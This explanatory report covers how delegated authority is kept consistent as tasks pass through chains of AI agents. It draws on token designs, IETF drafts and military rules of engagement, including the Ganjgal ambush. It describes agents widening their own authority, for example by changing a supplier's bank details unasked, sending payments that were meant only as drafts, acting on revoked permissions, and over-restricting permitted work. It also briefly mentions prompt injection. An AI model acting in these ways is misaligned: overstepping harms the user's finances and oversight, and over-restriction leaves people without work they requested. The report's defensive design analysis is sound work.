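# Keeping delegated authority consistent as tasks pass through chains of AI agents

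## Tasks, authority and how the two come apart

Delegation means giving someone else a piece of work along with permission to carry it out. In the last few years, AI programs have begun to delegate. One program splits up a job and passes the parts to others, which may split them again. The goal of the job is usually passed on intact, but the limits on what anyone may do to achieve it are passed on less reliably. A program along the way can drop the limits, loosen them, tighten them too far, or keep following an old version after the person in charge has changed it.

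An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions as well as producing text. A language model interprets the situation and picks the next step. The model is connected to a memory, a set of tools (such as a browser, a database or a payment system) and a loop that feeds the result of each action back in. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) describe agents in roughly this way in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. An *orchestrator* is an agent that splits up a task, and a *sub-agent* is an agent that receives part of it. A *handoff* is the message or record that carries the work from one agent to the next. Richard and colleagues point out that handoffs are often in plain language, with one agent writing a paragraph that the next takes as its input. A *delegation chain* is the whole sequence of handoffs, from the person who wanted the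 work done to the agent that finally acts. The *principal* is the person or body at the top of the chain.

The main reason to split work among agents is that a model can attend to only so much text at once. This text is its context window, which fills up during a long job with every file read and every abandoned idea. *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's guide to its programming agent, gives this as the reason for handing side tasks to sub-agents. Each sub-agent is a separate copy of the model with its own empty window, and it returns only its result. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, the software engineer Garg (2026) argues that the time saved by working in parallel matters less than what a sub-agent keeps out of the orchestrator's window, though Garg calls the work exploratory and it rests on one incident. Splitting the work also lets agents specialise. In one military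 planning scenario from Richard and colleagues, an orchestrator assigns supply, strike options and intelligence collection to different sub-agents and merges their results.

Isolation makes sub-agents useful, but it also means that a sub-agent starting with an empty context window receives the user's limits only if the handoff includes them. If the handoff omits them, another part of the system has to enforce them.

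### A supplier payment

In an invented example, a user at a small company tells an orchestrator one morning to prepare the week's supplier payments. The total may not exceed 50,000 euros, the payments have to be ready by 17:00, and no money may leave the account before the user approves. The orchestrator may use two sub-agents, which may not delegate the work further. It starts an invoice agent, which matches invoices to suppliers and lists the amount to pay each one, and a payment agent, which enters those amounts in the bank's system as draft transfers. At 14:00 the user removes one supplier from the list. By then the invoice agent has finished, and the payment agent is halfway through a version that still includes that supplier.

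The task here is to have the payments ready by 17:00. The payment agent's ability is whatever its bank login lets it do, and a login that allows drafting a transfer may well allow sending it too. The agent's authority is what the user allowed, which is to draft payments to certain suppliers up to a set sum. This authority is narrower than the ability, and nobody could work it out from the task alone.

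*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, identifies the same gap in the credentials that agents carry. An agent may hold a valid *token*, a signed digital record it presents when asking to act, and still lack authority for a particular request. Authentication establishes who is asking, while authorization is the separate decision whether the agent may take this action on this object for this person. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for what happens when a system skips authorization and a program uses its legitimate powers on behalf of someone who had no right to the result.

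Chains of agents make the decision easy to skip. A person can click "Allow" to give one application a limited token, but this arrangement doesn't obviously extend to a chain in which each agent delegates to the next. According to O'Reilly's *Who Authorized That*, each further step either reuses the original token, which gives the last agent more power than its part of the job needs, or has no token at all, which leaves its actions untraceable. Protocols for messages between agents let them find each other and exchange work, but provide no way to tell whether an action legitimately follows from what someone upstream permitted.

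### Orders and rules of engagement

Armed forces have dealt with this for much longer, partly by separating tasks from authority in writing. An operation order assigns a unit its mission and tasks. *Rules of engagement* (ROE) set out when and within what limits the unit may use force. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, a reference work for US military lawyers, gives the official American definition of ROE as directives from a competent military authority on the "circumstances and limitations" under which US forces start or continue combat.

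Real ROE are usually secret. The most usable public text is the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a teaching guide by officers and lawyers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States. It states that operation orders and similar instruments, not ROE, assign missions and tasks and give tactical instructions.

In the sample operation, a multinational force has the task of enforcing United Nations sanctions against a fictional country, Alpha, by stopping ships. Its rules allow warning shots, but disabling fire requires approval from the operation's commander. Disabling fire impairs a vessel's ability to manoeuvre without sinking it. Boarding a ship that refuses to cooperate requires approval from one level above the commander. A captain can therefore have the task of stopping a smuggler and a gun capable of doing it, but still need approval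 before firing to disable the ship.

Then the smugglers start using the territorial waters of a neighbouring country, Bravo. The operation's commander asks for authority to follow them in, but the next commander up refuses for now because the UN Secretary-General is pursuing diplomacy. The task is still to stop the smuggling, and the ships are able to enter Bravo's waters, but they don't have the authority to do so.

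Under the handbook, commanders must also assume that they have no authority for an action the rules do not mention, except in self-defence or for ordinary freedom of navigation. A sample chart for a four-nation force shows how much authority can differ between countries as a result. Only one country's ships may board vessels, and one country's ships may not even fire warning shots. The chart does not record what the ships can physically do.

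Military orders only partly separate tasks from authority. ROE are often an annex to the order that assigns the mission, and Cole and colleagues warn that guidance on force can also appear elsewhere in an order, so staff have to check the parts against each other. In some countries ROE are binding commands, and in others they are guidance. A teaching text is also poor evidence of how well forces separate the two under pressure. Still, a reader of the sample annex can tell which lines permit something, whereas a prose handoff between two agents may put the goal, background and a crucial limit in the same paragraph without marking which is which.

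Some researchers who design agent systems now argue for a comparable separation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines delegation as a series of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, specifies roles and boundaries, makes the intent clear and establishes trust between the parties. By this definition, delegation is more than dividing a task into manageable pieces, and a task description alone leaves out much of what it involves. Routine outsourcing to a software subroutine does not count. In a chain, an agent may be given the job of finding others to do the work, so delegating can itself be delegated. An agent that passes work down remains answerable for it. If A delegates to B and B to C, A holds B liable for C's mistake, and B has to take it up with C. The paper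 proposes this design but does not test it.

### What a grant contains

A *grant* is one recorded act of giving authority. Writers on agent security list its contents in different ways. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) describes delegation as a bounded transfer with a record of its parent grant, a scope, an expiry, obligations and terms for revocation (withdrawal before the expiry). *Overlaying Governance* (2026) instead distinguishes types of delegation, including full delegation without constraints, delegation that can be passed on for only a fixed number of steps, and delegation valid only for a certain time. Together, these descriptions give a grant about seven parts.

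| Part of the grant | Supplier payments (invented) | Disabling fire in the Sanremo sample |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | The orchestrator and, through it, the invoice and payment agents | The units of the operation |
| Which action | Drafting payments | Firing to impair a vessel's manoeuvring |
| Which object | Suppliers on the user's list | Vessels defying the sanctions |
| Conditions | At most 50,000 euros in total; no sending before the user approves | Inside the area of operations, with the operation commander's approval |
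| Expiry | 17:00 | No date; the rule stands until a superior cancels it |
| Right to pass it on | To the two sub-agents and no further | Commanders may tighten the rule for their own units, never loosen it |
| Who may change it | The user | The commander of the multinational force |

In the expiry row, it is easy to confuse a deadline with the end of permission. The user's instruction gives 17:00 as a deadline, which is part of the task. Permission may or may not end then too, and a person typing the instruction might never think about it. If it does, a payment drafted at 17:30 is unauthorised as well as late, but an agent that treats the time only as a deadline would see every reason to carry on and finish.

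Conditions can be much finer-grained than a spending cap. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes six limits for a chain: how many times agents may delegate onward, how much total damage their actions could do, how many irreversible effects they may cause, how sensitive the data may be, how far they may combine actions across domains, and how much computing they may use. The surrounding system sets these limits at the start of a session and tracks how much of each has been used, and the agents cannot renegotiate them.

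The right to pass authority on also needs to be specified separately. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "meta-permissions" governing which permissions an agent may give to others. They reason that an agent can be good at a job and still be a poor judge of who else could do it safely. For example, the payment agent's reliability at entering transfers would not justify letting it choose a subcontractor.

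### Too late, too much, too little

*Stale authority* is authority still in use after someone has changed or withdrawn it, or after the facts it rested on have changed. For example, the user removes the supplier at 14:00, and the payment agent drafts a transfer to that supplier at 14:10. The agent's copy of the grant still permits the transfer, because the amount is under the cap, the deadline is hours away and the supplier is on the agent's list.

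*Agent-ZTA* (2026), a security model for chains of agents, distinguishes the bound of the authority that a delegation confers from the portion that an agent may exercise right now. The user's decision at 14:00 reduced that portion but did not change the bound in the payment agent's copy. A rule that no agent may pass on more authority than it holds would not catch this, because no agent did so. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, treats delegation as needing both a scope that others can verify and rules for maintaining that scope while the work goes on.

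*Silent widening* happens when an agent comes to treat more actions as permitted without a decision by anyone entitled to permit them. Say an invoice shows a new bank account number, and the payment agent updates the supplier's stored details so that the draft will go through. The user never allowed the update, and changing account details is a common way to steal from a company. This failure is hard for the agent to notice because inferring permission from a goal looks like diligence.

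*Over-restriction* is the opposite problem, in which limits tighten along a chain until they block work the principal wanted. The orchestrator restates "send nothing before approval" as "do not use the bank's system before approval". The payment agent obeys, so the user has nothing to approve at 17:00. Coalitions risk a similar problem when partners with different national rules look for a text they can all accept. Cole and colleagues advise negotiating over the differences instead of settling for the lowest common denominator.

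A defence against one of these failures can cause another. The Sanremo rules treat silence as refusal, which strongly guards against widening but causes over-restriction whenever the drafters forget something. To address this, the handbook says a commander who finds the rules unclear or insufficient must ask for clarification at once, which is sensible if somebody can answer in time.

### Tallam's division of the problem

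Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, sorts the same problems by cause. Much of the security debate about agents concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. Tallam argues that a perfect cure for prompt injection would still leave a separate problem, because agents that retrieve data, delegate and combine results can exceed someone's authority without an attacker.

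Tallam models a workflow as a graph in which each point is an action by an agent (retrieving, transforming, combining or returning something) and each arrow is a flow of data. The function auth(*s*, *r*, *t*) returns "allow" or "deny" for a subject *s* requesting a resource *r* at time *t*. Another function, delegate(*s*₁, *s*₂, *t*), gives the permissions that *s*₁ transfers to *s*₂ at time *t*. Tallam then separates three sub-problems.

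*Transitive delegation* is the problem of deciding what authority an agent has when it acts for another agent that acts for a person. If every agent inherits all of the person's authority, most get far too much, but if each works only under its own separate identity, it may have too little to finish its task. Tallam wants each agent's authority to be bounded, auditable and revocable at any point, and not to accumulate along the chain. Actions further down the chain should require the person's own permission, but that permission alone should not be enough to authorize them.

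*Aggregation inference* occurs when each access is permitted but the combination is not. Two data sets that are harmless separately can together identify a patient or expose a deal. Tallam regards this problem as unsolved in general, partly because the component that combines the data is a neural network whose behaviour nobody has formally specified. A simpler version can occur with payments. If the orchestrator had split the suppliers between two payment agents and told each it could draft up to 50,000 euros, together they could have drafted 90,000 euros in payments without either exceeding its limit.

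*Temporal validity* concerns when a system checks authority. A check at the start is simple, but in the supplier example it would let the removed supplier through. A check at every access would catch the change, but some workflows would stop halfway and might need to be partly undone. A check just before delivery keeps forbidden results from reaching anyone, though the agents may have spent hours on work that nobody can use. Tallam treats the choice as a decision for whoever governs the system, not a purely technical one.

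Tallam's worked example has all three problems in one request. An analyst evaluating a company asks for a summary of liabilities that could change its valuation. The orchestrator divides this into financial records, legal annexes and a review committee's memo. The retrieval agent is allowed into the deal's document room but not the restricted workspace that holds the memo. A synthesis agent writes the summary from what it receives. The analyst may be entitled to a partial answer, but one that looks complete would be worse than none, because the missing memo concerns the kind of liability the analyst asked about. Checking each access separately would not reveal this problem, so one has to look at the whole chain.

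Stale authority is a failure of temporal validity. Widening and over-restriction are the two ways of getting transitive delegation wrong, and aggregation is a form of widening in which no single grant grows. Tallam supports the scheme with three faults from one company's production platform, all caused by ordinary engineering rather than attacks, but concedes that three cases from a single system do not prove a formal model. All three faults left someone with more authority than intended. This may reflect which errors go unnoticed, since work stops and somebody complains when an agent has too little authority, but continues when it has too much.

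### Soldiers and software

Military chains of command are a useful comparison for chains of AI agents. Both pass authority through many intermediaries, changes at the top take time to reach the bottom, and nobody at any level sees the whole situation. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists what military units that work with robots have to cope with: narrow bandwidth, delay, intermittent signals, the death of a leader, and a subordinate cut off from the team's purpose. The two kinds of chain are also starting to merge. Richard and colleagues report that in June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which is meant to use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders.

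The differences are large, though, and they affect which military remedies could carry over. The most obvious is speed. Richard and colleagues note that delegation between agents raises the tempo and scale of activity. It also shortens the time between a failure and its consequences. A correction that takes ten minutes to pass down a chain may be fast enough for a battalion but too slow to help a payment agent.

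An orchestrator can start twenty more instances of the same model and give each one whatever token it chooses to share. This has no military counterpart, because an army cannot copy a sergeant. The copies are also likely to misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, so assigning more of them to a job is not equivalent to getting independent readings of the instructions.

Training matters because written rules are short. Cole and colleagues provide pocket cards that summarise the rules of engagement for individual soldiers, but insist that a card is no substitute for rehearsing the rules in realistic scenarios. A soldier reading the card has already practised the rules, whereas a sub-agent has usually never practised its user's rules and works from its model's general training and the text of the handoff. Hepworth and colleagues ask how far machines can meet the principles of mission command,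 the Western doctrine of giving subordinates a purpose and trusting their initiative. For a number of those principles they answer "Yes and No", depending on the machine's role.

Chains of AI agents also lack the deterrent of punishment. A soldier knows that exceeding the rules can lead to a court martial, whereas a sub-agent may cease to exist as soon as it returns its result. Tomašev and colleagues propose substitutes, such as reputation records and deposits that an agent forfeits for bad work, but for now the consequences fall on people further up the chain.

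The Sanremo rule on silence points to another difference between soldiers and agents. A soldier whose orders do not cover a situation can still act in self-defence, because that right does not ordinarily depend on the mission's rules. An agent has no equivalent right, so when its grant does not cover a situation or has lapsed, it has no authority to act, even if its task is unfinished.

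## The rule that authority may shrink but not grow at each handoff

Many designs for chains of agents start from attenuation, the rule that an agent may pass on no more authority than it holds. Sharma and Shah require that a delegated scope not exceed the scope of its parent grant. A program can apply this rule only if "more" is defined exactly.

Let *A* be the set of actions a grant permits, *S* the set of objects those actions may touch, *b* the budget, *e* the end time and *d* the number of further handoffs the grant allows. A child grant, marked with a dash, is valid only if

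*A*′ ⊆ *A*,  *S*′ ⊆ *S*,  *b*′ ≤ *b*,  *e*′ ≤ *e*,  *d*′ < *d*

where ⊆ means "is contained in". Every other condition on the parent also binds the child, which may carry extra conditions of its own. If a grant allows different actions on different objects, the comparison has to run on pairs. Suppose an orchestrator may draft payments to supplier X but only view the invoices of supplier Y. It must not be able to hand on permission to draft payments to Y, even though "draft" and "Y" both appear in its grant.

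If every handoff passes this test, the last agent's grant lies within the principal's, however long the chain is. But the test compares one child with one parent, and a parent can have several children at once. Budgets therefore need a further condition:

*u* + *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *b*

Here *u* is the amount already spent, and *b*₁ to *b*ₙ are the unspent amounts set aside for children whose grants are still open.

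In a variation of the supplier payments example, the cap is 50,000 euros, but the user lets the orchestrator start any number of payment agents.

| Event | Spent | Set aside | Left to grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator starts work | 0 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Payment agent A receives 30,000 | 0 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Payment agent B receives 20,000 | 0 | 50,000 | 0 |
| The orchestrator tries to give agent C 5,000 and fails | 0 | 50,000 | 0 |
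| Agent A finishes after drafting 24,000, and its grant ends | 24,000 | 20,000 | 6,000 |
| The orchestrator tries again with 5,000 for agent C | 24,000 | 25,000 | 1,000 |

The bank, or whatever service issues the grants, should keep this running total, because the orchestrator is a language model and can lose count. The service also has to handle requests one at a time. Otherwise, if two requests arrive together, it could approve both against the same 6,000 euros.

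Setting money aside also has a drawback. Agent A never needed its last 6,000 euros, but they sat idle while agent C's supplier waited. The bank could avoid this by counting only actual drafts against the 50,000 euros, but an agent might then discover halfway through its list that the others had used up the money.

### Restrictions that an agent cannot remove

If the limits exist only as text in a handoff, they depend on the next agent reading them correctly and obeying them. Putting them in the token lets the bank check them regardless of what the agent believes. But the agent holds the token and could try to edit it.

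Macaroons, a token format that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, prevent this with a keyed hash. This is a function that turns a text and a secret key into a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but nobody can work back from the code to the key. Suppose the bank has a secret key *k* and issues the orchestrator a token with the identifier *id*. The bank computes

*t*₀ = H(*k*, *id*)

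and gives the orchestrator *id* and *t*₀. To restrict the token for agent A, the orchestrator adds a line *c*₁, such as "total at most 30,000 euros", and uses the old code as the key for a new one:

*t*₁ = H(*t*₀, *c*₁)

It sends agent A the identifier, the line and *t*₁, but not *t*₀. When agent A presents the token, the bank starts from *k*, recomputes each code in order and compares the last one with the code it received. If agent A deleted *c*₁, it would need *t*₀ to produce a matching code, and it cannot compute *t*₀ from *t*₁.

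The bank then requires every line to hold. Agent A may add "total at most 80,000 euros", but this has no effect because the 30,000 euro limit still applies. A macaroon therefore narrows authority without anyone comparing the new limit with the old one.

The weakness is that checking a token requires *k*, and anyone with *k* can also make new tokens. This is harmless while one bank both issues and checks the tokens, but in a chain that crosses several companies, every company that could check tokens could also forge them. For this reason, Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, rejects macaroons and uses digital signatures, which the signer makes with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key.

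### Checking a signed chain

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) presents a working system with signed chains. AgentCap sits between agents and their tools. When an agent proposes an action, a policy engine decides whether to issue a token for it, and a separate gateway checks the token before the call reaches the tool. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money covers one payment and lasts 30 seconds. The agent must already hold a valid token for reading the balance.

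An agent with a token may delegate to another agent in the same session. AgentCap accepts the child token only if

*a*′ = *a*,  *r*′ = *r*,  *b*′ ≤ *b*,  *e*′ ≤ *e*,  *d*′ < *d*

where *a* is the action and *r* the resource. The budget *b* counts calls, not money. The equals signs make this stricter than the general rule, since a child keeps exactly its parent's action and resource and can lose only calls, time and onward handoffs. A program can check equality without understanding what the resource is. The price is coarseness: a supervisor whose token covers all of an account's transfers cannot use these fields to hand a worker the transfers to four suppliers.

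When a worker presents a token it received from a supervisor, the gateway first checks the supervisor's signature on the token. It then compares the token's limits with a snapshot of the supervisor's own limits, taken at the time of delegation, and checks whether anyone has revoked the token. The gateway repeats these checks at each earlier handoff until it reaches the original token, which must carry the policy engine's signature. It checks the whole chain on every call and rejects the call if any link fails.

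In two controlled scenarios, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. The median time to handle a three-level chain was about 0.15 milliseconds, so the check adds little delay. Nine attempts is a small sample, however, and the paper's much larger benchmark tests concern prompt injection and do not isolate delegation. The design also assumes that nobody can bypass the gateway and that the policy is correct. If the policy gives the supervisor too much authority, the gateway will approve chains that pass on the excess.

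Depth limits stop an agent from extending a chain indefinitely. The sample AgentCap policy allows a maximum depth of three, while Asor recommends a low limit and gives five as an example. In Asor's design, a token partway down the chain may carry a lower limit than the original, but the published check on chain length uses only the original token's limit. So if an orchestrator sets a lower limit to stop its own sub-agents from delegating, this check won't enforce it.

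Neither design would stop the third grant in the supplier example. AgentCap requires each child's budget to stay within the parent's, but ten children could each receive the full amount. Asor acknowledges that the token format does not limit how many children a parent creates, and leaves that limit to the infrastructure that issues tokens. A signed chain records one line of descent, while a combined budget also depends on siblings, which appear in other chains.

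### Why a list of names is not enough

Companies that want to control agents usually start with OAuth, the standard behind the "Allow" button. A 2020 extension, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), lets a program swap one token for another when it calls a further service. The new token can contain an "act" claim, a field that identifies who is acting. If the orchestrator called the payment agent, the payment agent appears in the outer claim and the orchestrator is nested inside it.

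The "act" field names the agents in the delegation chain but doesn't record what each was permitted to do. Suppose the user allowed the orchestrator only to draft transfers, but a misconfigured authorization server, the service that issues the tokens, gives the payment agent a token for drafting and sending. The bank can see from "act" that the orchestrator came before the payment agent, but not that the orchestrator never had permission to send. Under RFC 8693, as Asor explains, the bank should base its decision only on the token's main contents and the current actor, and treat the earlier names as history for auditors. An authorization server may well narrow the permissions at each exchange, but the bank has to trust that it did.

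Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, point out a further weakness. The authorization server alone writes the "act" claim, with no proof that the orchestrator agreed to delegate anything. Their draft adds a second field, "delegation_chain", with one record for each handoff. The record identifies both agents and the time, and it can include the permissions passed on. The server must sign it. The draft recommends that the delegating agent sign it too, so that a compromised server could not invent a delegation and an agent could not later deny one. The scope of each handoff must be the same as the previous one or narrower. For a risky delegation, or the first to an unfamiliar agent, the server can stop and ask the user.

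In Asor's draft, whoever receives the token makes the comparison. Each child token contains a hash of the exact bytes of its parent, so an attacker can't present a genuine child with a broader token as its supposed parent. The bank verifies the signatures and hashes, then the depth, and then checks that each token's authority lies within that of the one before. A limit in the parent must also appear in the child, because leaving it out would mean "unlimited". The bank then checks the dates, confirms that the presenter holds the right private key, and looks for revocations in a stored list before it considers the action. It can do all this without contacting the authorization server.

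AgentCap rejects as malformed any request for more authority than the parent has, whereas Asor's scheme grants the child the part of the request that falls within the parent's authority. Under a 50,000 euro cap, an agent that asks for 80,000 gets 50,000. This is convenient, but an agent that doesn't read its new token may plan as if it had the full 80,000.

Both drafts are first versions that individual authors submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, and neither is a standard. Anyone may submit such a draft, and it expires after at most six months unless someone updates or replaces it. The June 2026 version from Liu and colleagues expires on 8 December 2026, and Asor's, dated 27 August 2026, expires on 28 February 2027. Asor lists other proposals for agent tokens and aims to converge with two of them, so the field names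 may well change. Liu and colleagues cover only straight chains. They leave for later work the case where two branches meet again at the same agent, which is routine when an orchestrator merges results.

### Subtracting downwards, adding from above

American military rules have a similar asymmetry. The Standing Rules of Engagement are the default rules for US operations abroad. Most of the text is secret, but *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter of the *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, describes the structure. Commanders adapt the default with "supplemental measures", and what a measure can do depends on who may issue it.

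Measures reserved to the President, the Secretary of Defense or the commander of a whole region generally allow a weapon, tactic or operation that the rules otherwise restrict. The measures delegated to lower commanders are all restrictive, and a lower commander who wants more authority has to request it from above. Outside the reserved matters, a commander may generally use any available weapon or tactic, and reasonable force, without asking first. Because this starting authority is already broad, a subordinate's own measures only narrow it. The Sanremo handbook takes the opposite approach and treats silence as refusal.

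Under the American rules, a commander who further restricts rules approved by the Secretary of Defense must also report the restriction up the chain of command to the Secretary. The token systems have no such duty. The chapter gives no reason for the American requirement, but a superior who plans on a unit being able to do something needs to know when an officer in between has taken that ability away. AgentCap writes delegations to a shared audit log, where a later investigator could find an overly tight grant, but no one has to tell the principal while the work is going on.

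The inequalities at the start of this section also lack such a safeguard, so a grant with no permitted actions and a budget of zero satisfies all of them.

### Afghanistan, 2009 and 2010

In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led coalition in Afghanistan, issued a directive on the use of force. International forces had reportedly killed 828 Afghan civilians the year before, and McChrystal believed such deaths could lose the war. The ICRC's *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force* reproduces the public part of the text, which told leaders at all levels to "scrutinize and limit" air support against homes and other places where civilians were likely to be. It allowed bombs and artillery against residential compounds only under narrow conditions, which remain secret. A note added that commanders could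 still protect their troops in self-defence when no other option would counter the threat.

McChrystal wrote that no directive could prescribe the right use of force for every situation, and asked the whole force to follow his directive's intent. That intent passed through several levels of command before it reached an officer with a request for artillery. Nothing in the public text barred commanders at those levels from adding their own restrictions.

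On 8 September 2009, about 90 Afghan soldiers and border police, with about a dozen American trainers, entered the Ganjgal valley near the Pakistani border to search a village and meet its elders. Insurgents ambushed them just after dawn, and the trainers called for artillery from an operations centre at a nearby American base. According to the official investigation's summary, as described in Truthout's *Officers Absent as Afghan Ambush Killed Five US Troops*, a reprint of a McClatchy report, gunners fired four salvoes in the first hour, three of them ineffective. The centre then authorised no more from 6:39 until 16:15. Five Americans, eight Afghan soldiers and an Afghan interpreter died.

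The investigators mainly blamed absent leadership. The base's commander was on leave and the deputy was elsewhere. The two senior officers present, both majors, kept leaving the operations centre, and a captain from the night shift was in charge for more than four hours after the shooting began. One major gave several reasons for refusing artillery, including uncertainty about where friendly troops were, the closeness of the village and garbled radio calls. The investigators did not think that confusion on the radio adequately explained so long a silence. The command's summary, Combined Joint Task Force-82's *Ganjgal investigation findings released* (2010), adds that the right people had not taken part in planning the artillery and air support.

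An officer refused to send a helicopter gunship that was minutes away because the requests had not come through brigade headquarters and the aircraft belonged to another operation. The investigators called this decision "technically correct on procedural grounds" but devastating in its effects, and thought the officer should have diverted the helicopter.

Accounts differ on how much McChrystal's directive contributed to the refusals. The investigators concluded that it did not cause the failure to provide artillery, but officers in the battle believed that it had. Captain William Swenson, who called for artillery repeatedly and later received the Medal of Honor, told them that the directive made leaders reluctant to approve difficult requests. He also said that the operations centre had refused fire because civilians and their buildings were too close. The Department of Defense Inspector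 General's *Oversight Review of United States Forces-Afghanistan (USFOR-A) Investigation* (2013) reports these statements, though it examined how the army handled Swenson's medal, not the battle itself. *Rules of Engagement* (Amore, 2013), a law journal article critical of the 2009 rules, quotes the investigation on the same point. One of the reprimanded officers denied feeling constrained by the rules, but the investigators found that the perception "clearly existed in the minds of" leaders during and after the fight.

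Other explanations are plausible. *Did Fratricide Fears Stop Fire Support at Ganjgal?* (2010) suggests that the officers were more afraid of hitting their own side than of hitting civilians. According to *Ganjgal Investigation Shows Lack of Support from 10th Mountain* (2010), the investigators also saw that the battalion seemed less committed to supporting partner units than its own. A fire support sergeant and an air force controller tried to help early on, but higher levels overruled them.

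Ganjgal is therefore some evidence that authority can shrink in practice while the text stays the same, but only weak evidence that a written restriction caused any deaths. The directive kept an exception for self-defence, which surely covered an ambush with troops pinned down. Swenson also said that the same battalion used artillery more freely after the battle. If he is right, the directive had allowed more artillery fire than the battalion had been using.

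General David Petraeus took command in July 2010, when troops were complaining widely about the limits. In a 2016 article with Christopher Kolenda, Petraeus recalled that the existing directives were generally sound but that some lower commanders had been adding their own restrictions. Amore relays one soldier's account, from a newspaper column, that seems to fit this. A unit under mortar fire at night asked for a shell that only lights up the ground, and its superiors refused because of possible collateral damage. Another time they approved smoke to hide the unit but had it land a kilometre away, where it was useless.

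Petraeus's new directive took effect on 1 August 2010. Its public text, released by ISAF (2010), includes the sentence "Subordinate commanders are not authorized to further restrict this guidance without my approval." Before approving a strike, a commander still had to determine that no civilians were present. If that was impossible, the strike could go ahead only under two secret conditions concerning danger to friendly forces. But a battalion now had to apply these limits as Petraeus had written them.

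Petraeus and Kolenda report that from 2010 to 2012 civilian casualties caused by ISAF fell by 41 percent and American losses in ground engagements fell by 22 percent. Petraeus ran the policy they describe, and the figures cannot isolate the effect of one sentence because troop numbers, training and the directives all changed over that period. Still, the figures are evidence against the fear that protecting lower commanders' authority would necessarily lead to more civilian deaths.

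Attenuation requires a child's permissions to lie within the parent's, *A*′ ⊆ *A*. Petraeus added a floor *F*, a set of permissions the child must receive, so that *F* ⊆ *A*′ ⊆ *A*. He set the floor equal to the ceiling, *A*, unless he approved an exception. For software that would usually be a mistake. A battalion may meet almost any situation, so it needs most of its authority, whereas an invoice agent doesn't need permission to draft payments. A sensible floor for the payment agent would be much smaller. It would include permission to create drafts in the bank's system, because the agent cannot do its job without it.

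An issuing service could enforce such a floor by refusing to issue a token that lacked it. This would stop an orchestrator from granting too little authority, but it would not help if the payment agent had the permission and was too cautious to use it, which is closer to what seems to have happened at Ganjgal.

### Scopes that a program cannot compare

The subset test requires a program to decide whether one limit lies within another. Asor's draft defines five kinds of limit that a program can compare this way: a maximum, a list of allowed values, a list of forbidden values, a required beginning for a name or address, and a position in a ranking. The bank must refuse the action if it finds a kind of limit it does not recognise.

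People rarely give instructions in this form. Suppose the user says "pay our regular suppliers" and the orchestrator tells the payment agent to "pay approved vendors with outstanding invoices". The second phrase may cover fewer companies than the first, more companies, or a different group. Which of these is true depends on the company's records and on what the user meant by "regular", and a cryptographic check can't supply either. McChrystal's directive raises the same problem, because lawyers could dispute whether a battalion's local rule lay within an order to "scrutinize and limit" air support.

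Formal policy languages help only partly. Liu and colleagues let a delegation carry a policy written as a small program. They require each policy to be at least as strict as the one before it, but leave each implementation to work out how to compare them. AgentCap requires the agent to declare the purpose of each call and checks that the purpose is on an approved list. The language model that proposes the call also supplies the purpose, so Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao do not treat the declaration as evidence of good intent.

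Someone has to translate the user's sentence into fields before the rule can apply. If the translation turns "regular suppliers" into a list with one company too many, that company will still get paid, even though every later signature is valid and every later grant stays within the grant it came from. The rule also treats each permission separately, so it does not catch permitted actions that together produce a forbidden result.

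### Needs that nobody foresaw

The other limitation is that whoever writes a grant has to guess in advance what the work will require, and agents are useful largely because they work out the steps as they go. *Overlaying Governance* makes this objection to fixed tokens, arguing that agents come up with actions that no scope listed and that a token's contents do not change after a server issues it.

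Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran benchmarks comparing AgentCap with Progent, another system for restricting agents, in which a language model writes the permissions for each task. Progent's policies often limited a tool to the values that the model predicted from the task description, which blocked legitimate calls with other values. With no attacker present, GPT-4o completed 68 percent of the tasks under Progent and 78 percent under AgentCap. Across two models and two benchmarks, AgentCap reduced the share of attack-free tasks completed by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points compared with no protection. These tests concern permissions in general, not handoffs, but in a chain of agents, someone or something must guess which permissions the task needs at every handoff.

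Rules can also block work when they are combined. AgentCap includes a program that checks a policy before it is used, and in one customer-service policy it found that no agent could ever delete a customer's record. One rule required the agent to hold a second permission first, and another forbade holding both. A test that looked only for excessive authority would have missed this problem.

When a grant turns out to be too small, an agent further down the chain cannot enlarge it. Suppose the bank asks for a tax code before it accepts a draft to a foreign supplier, and the code is in a system that the payment agent isn't allowed to read. If the orchestrator has permission to read that system, it can issue a new grant. If it doesn't, the request has to go back to the user, just as an American commander who needs a permissive measure has to ask the level of command that holds it. If the user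 is in a meeting when the request arrives at 16:40, the supplier's payment will probably miss the deadline.

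## What is lost when a task is restated or summarised

A limit stated only in prose can disappear when one agent rewrites the task for the next. Suppose the user in the supplier payments example writes, "Prepare the payments, but send nothing before I approve." The orchestrator turns this into "Prepare this week's supplier payments and have them ready by 17:00." The goal and the deadline survive because the payment agent needs them to start, but it can start without the prohibition. If its bank login also allows sending, it may take "ready" to mean that the payments should be sent. This can happen without an attacker, even though each message looks sensible on its own.

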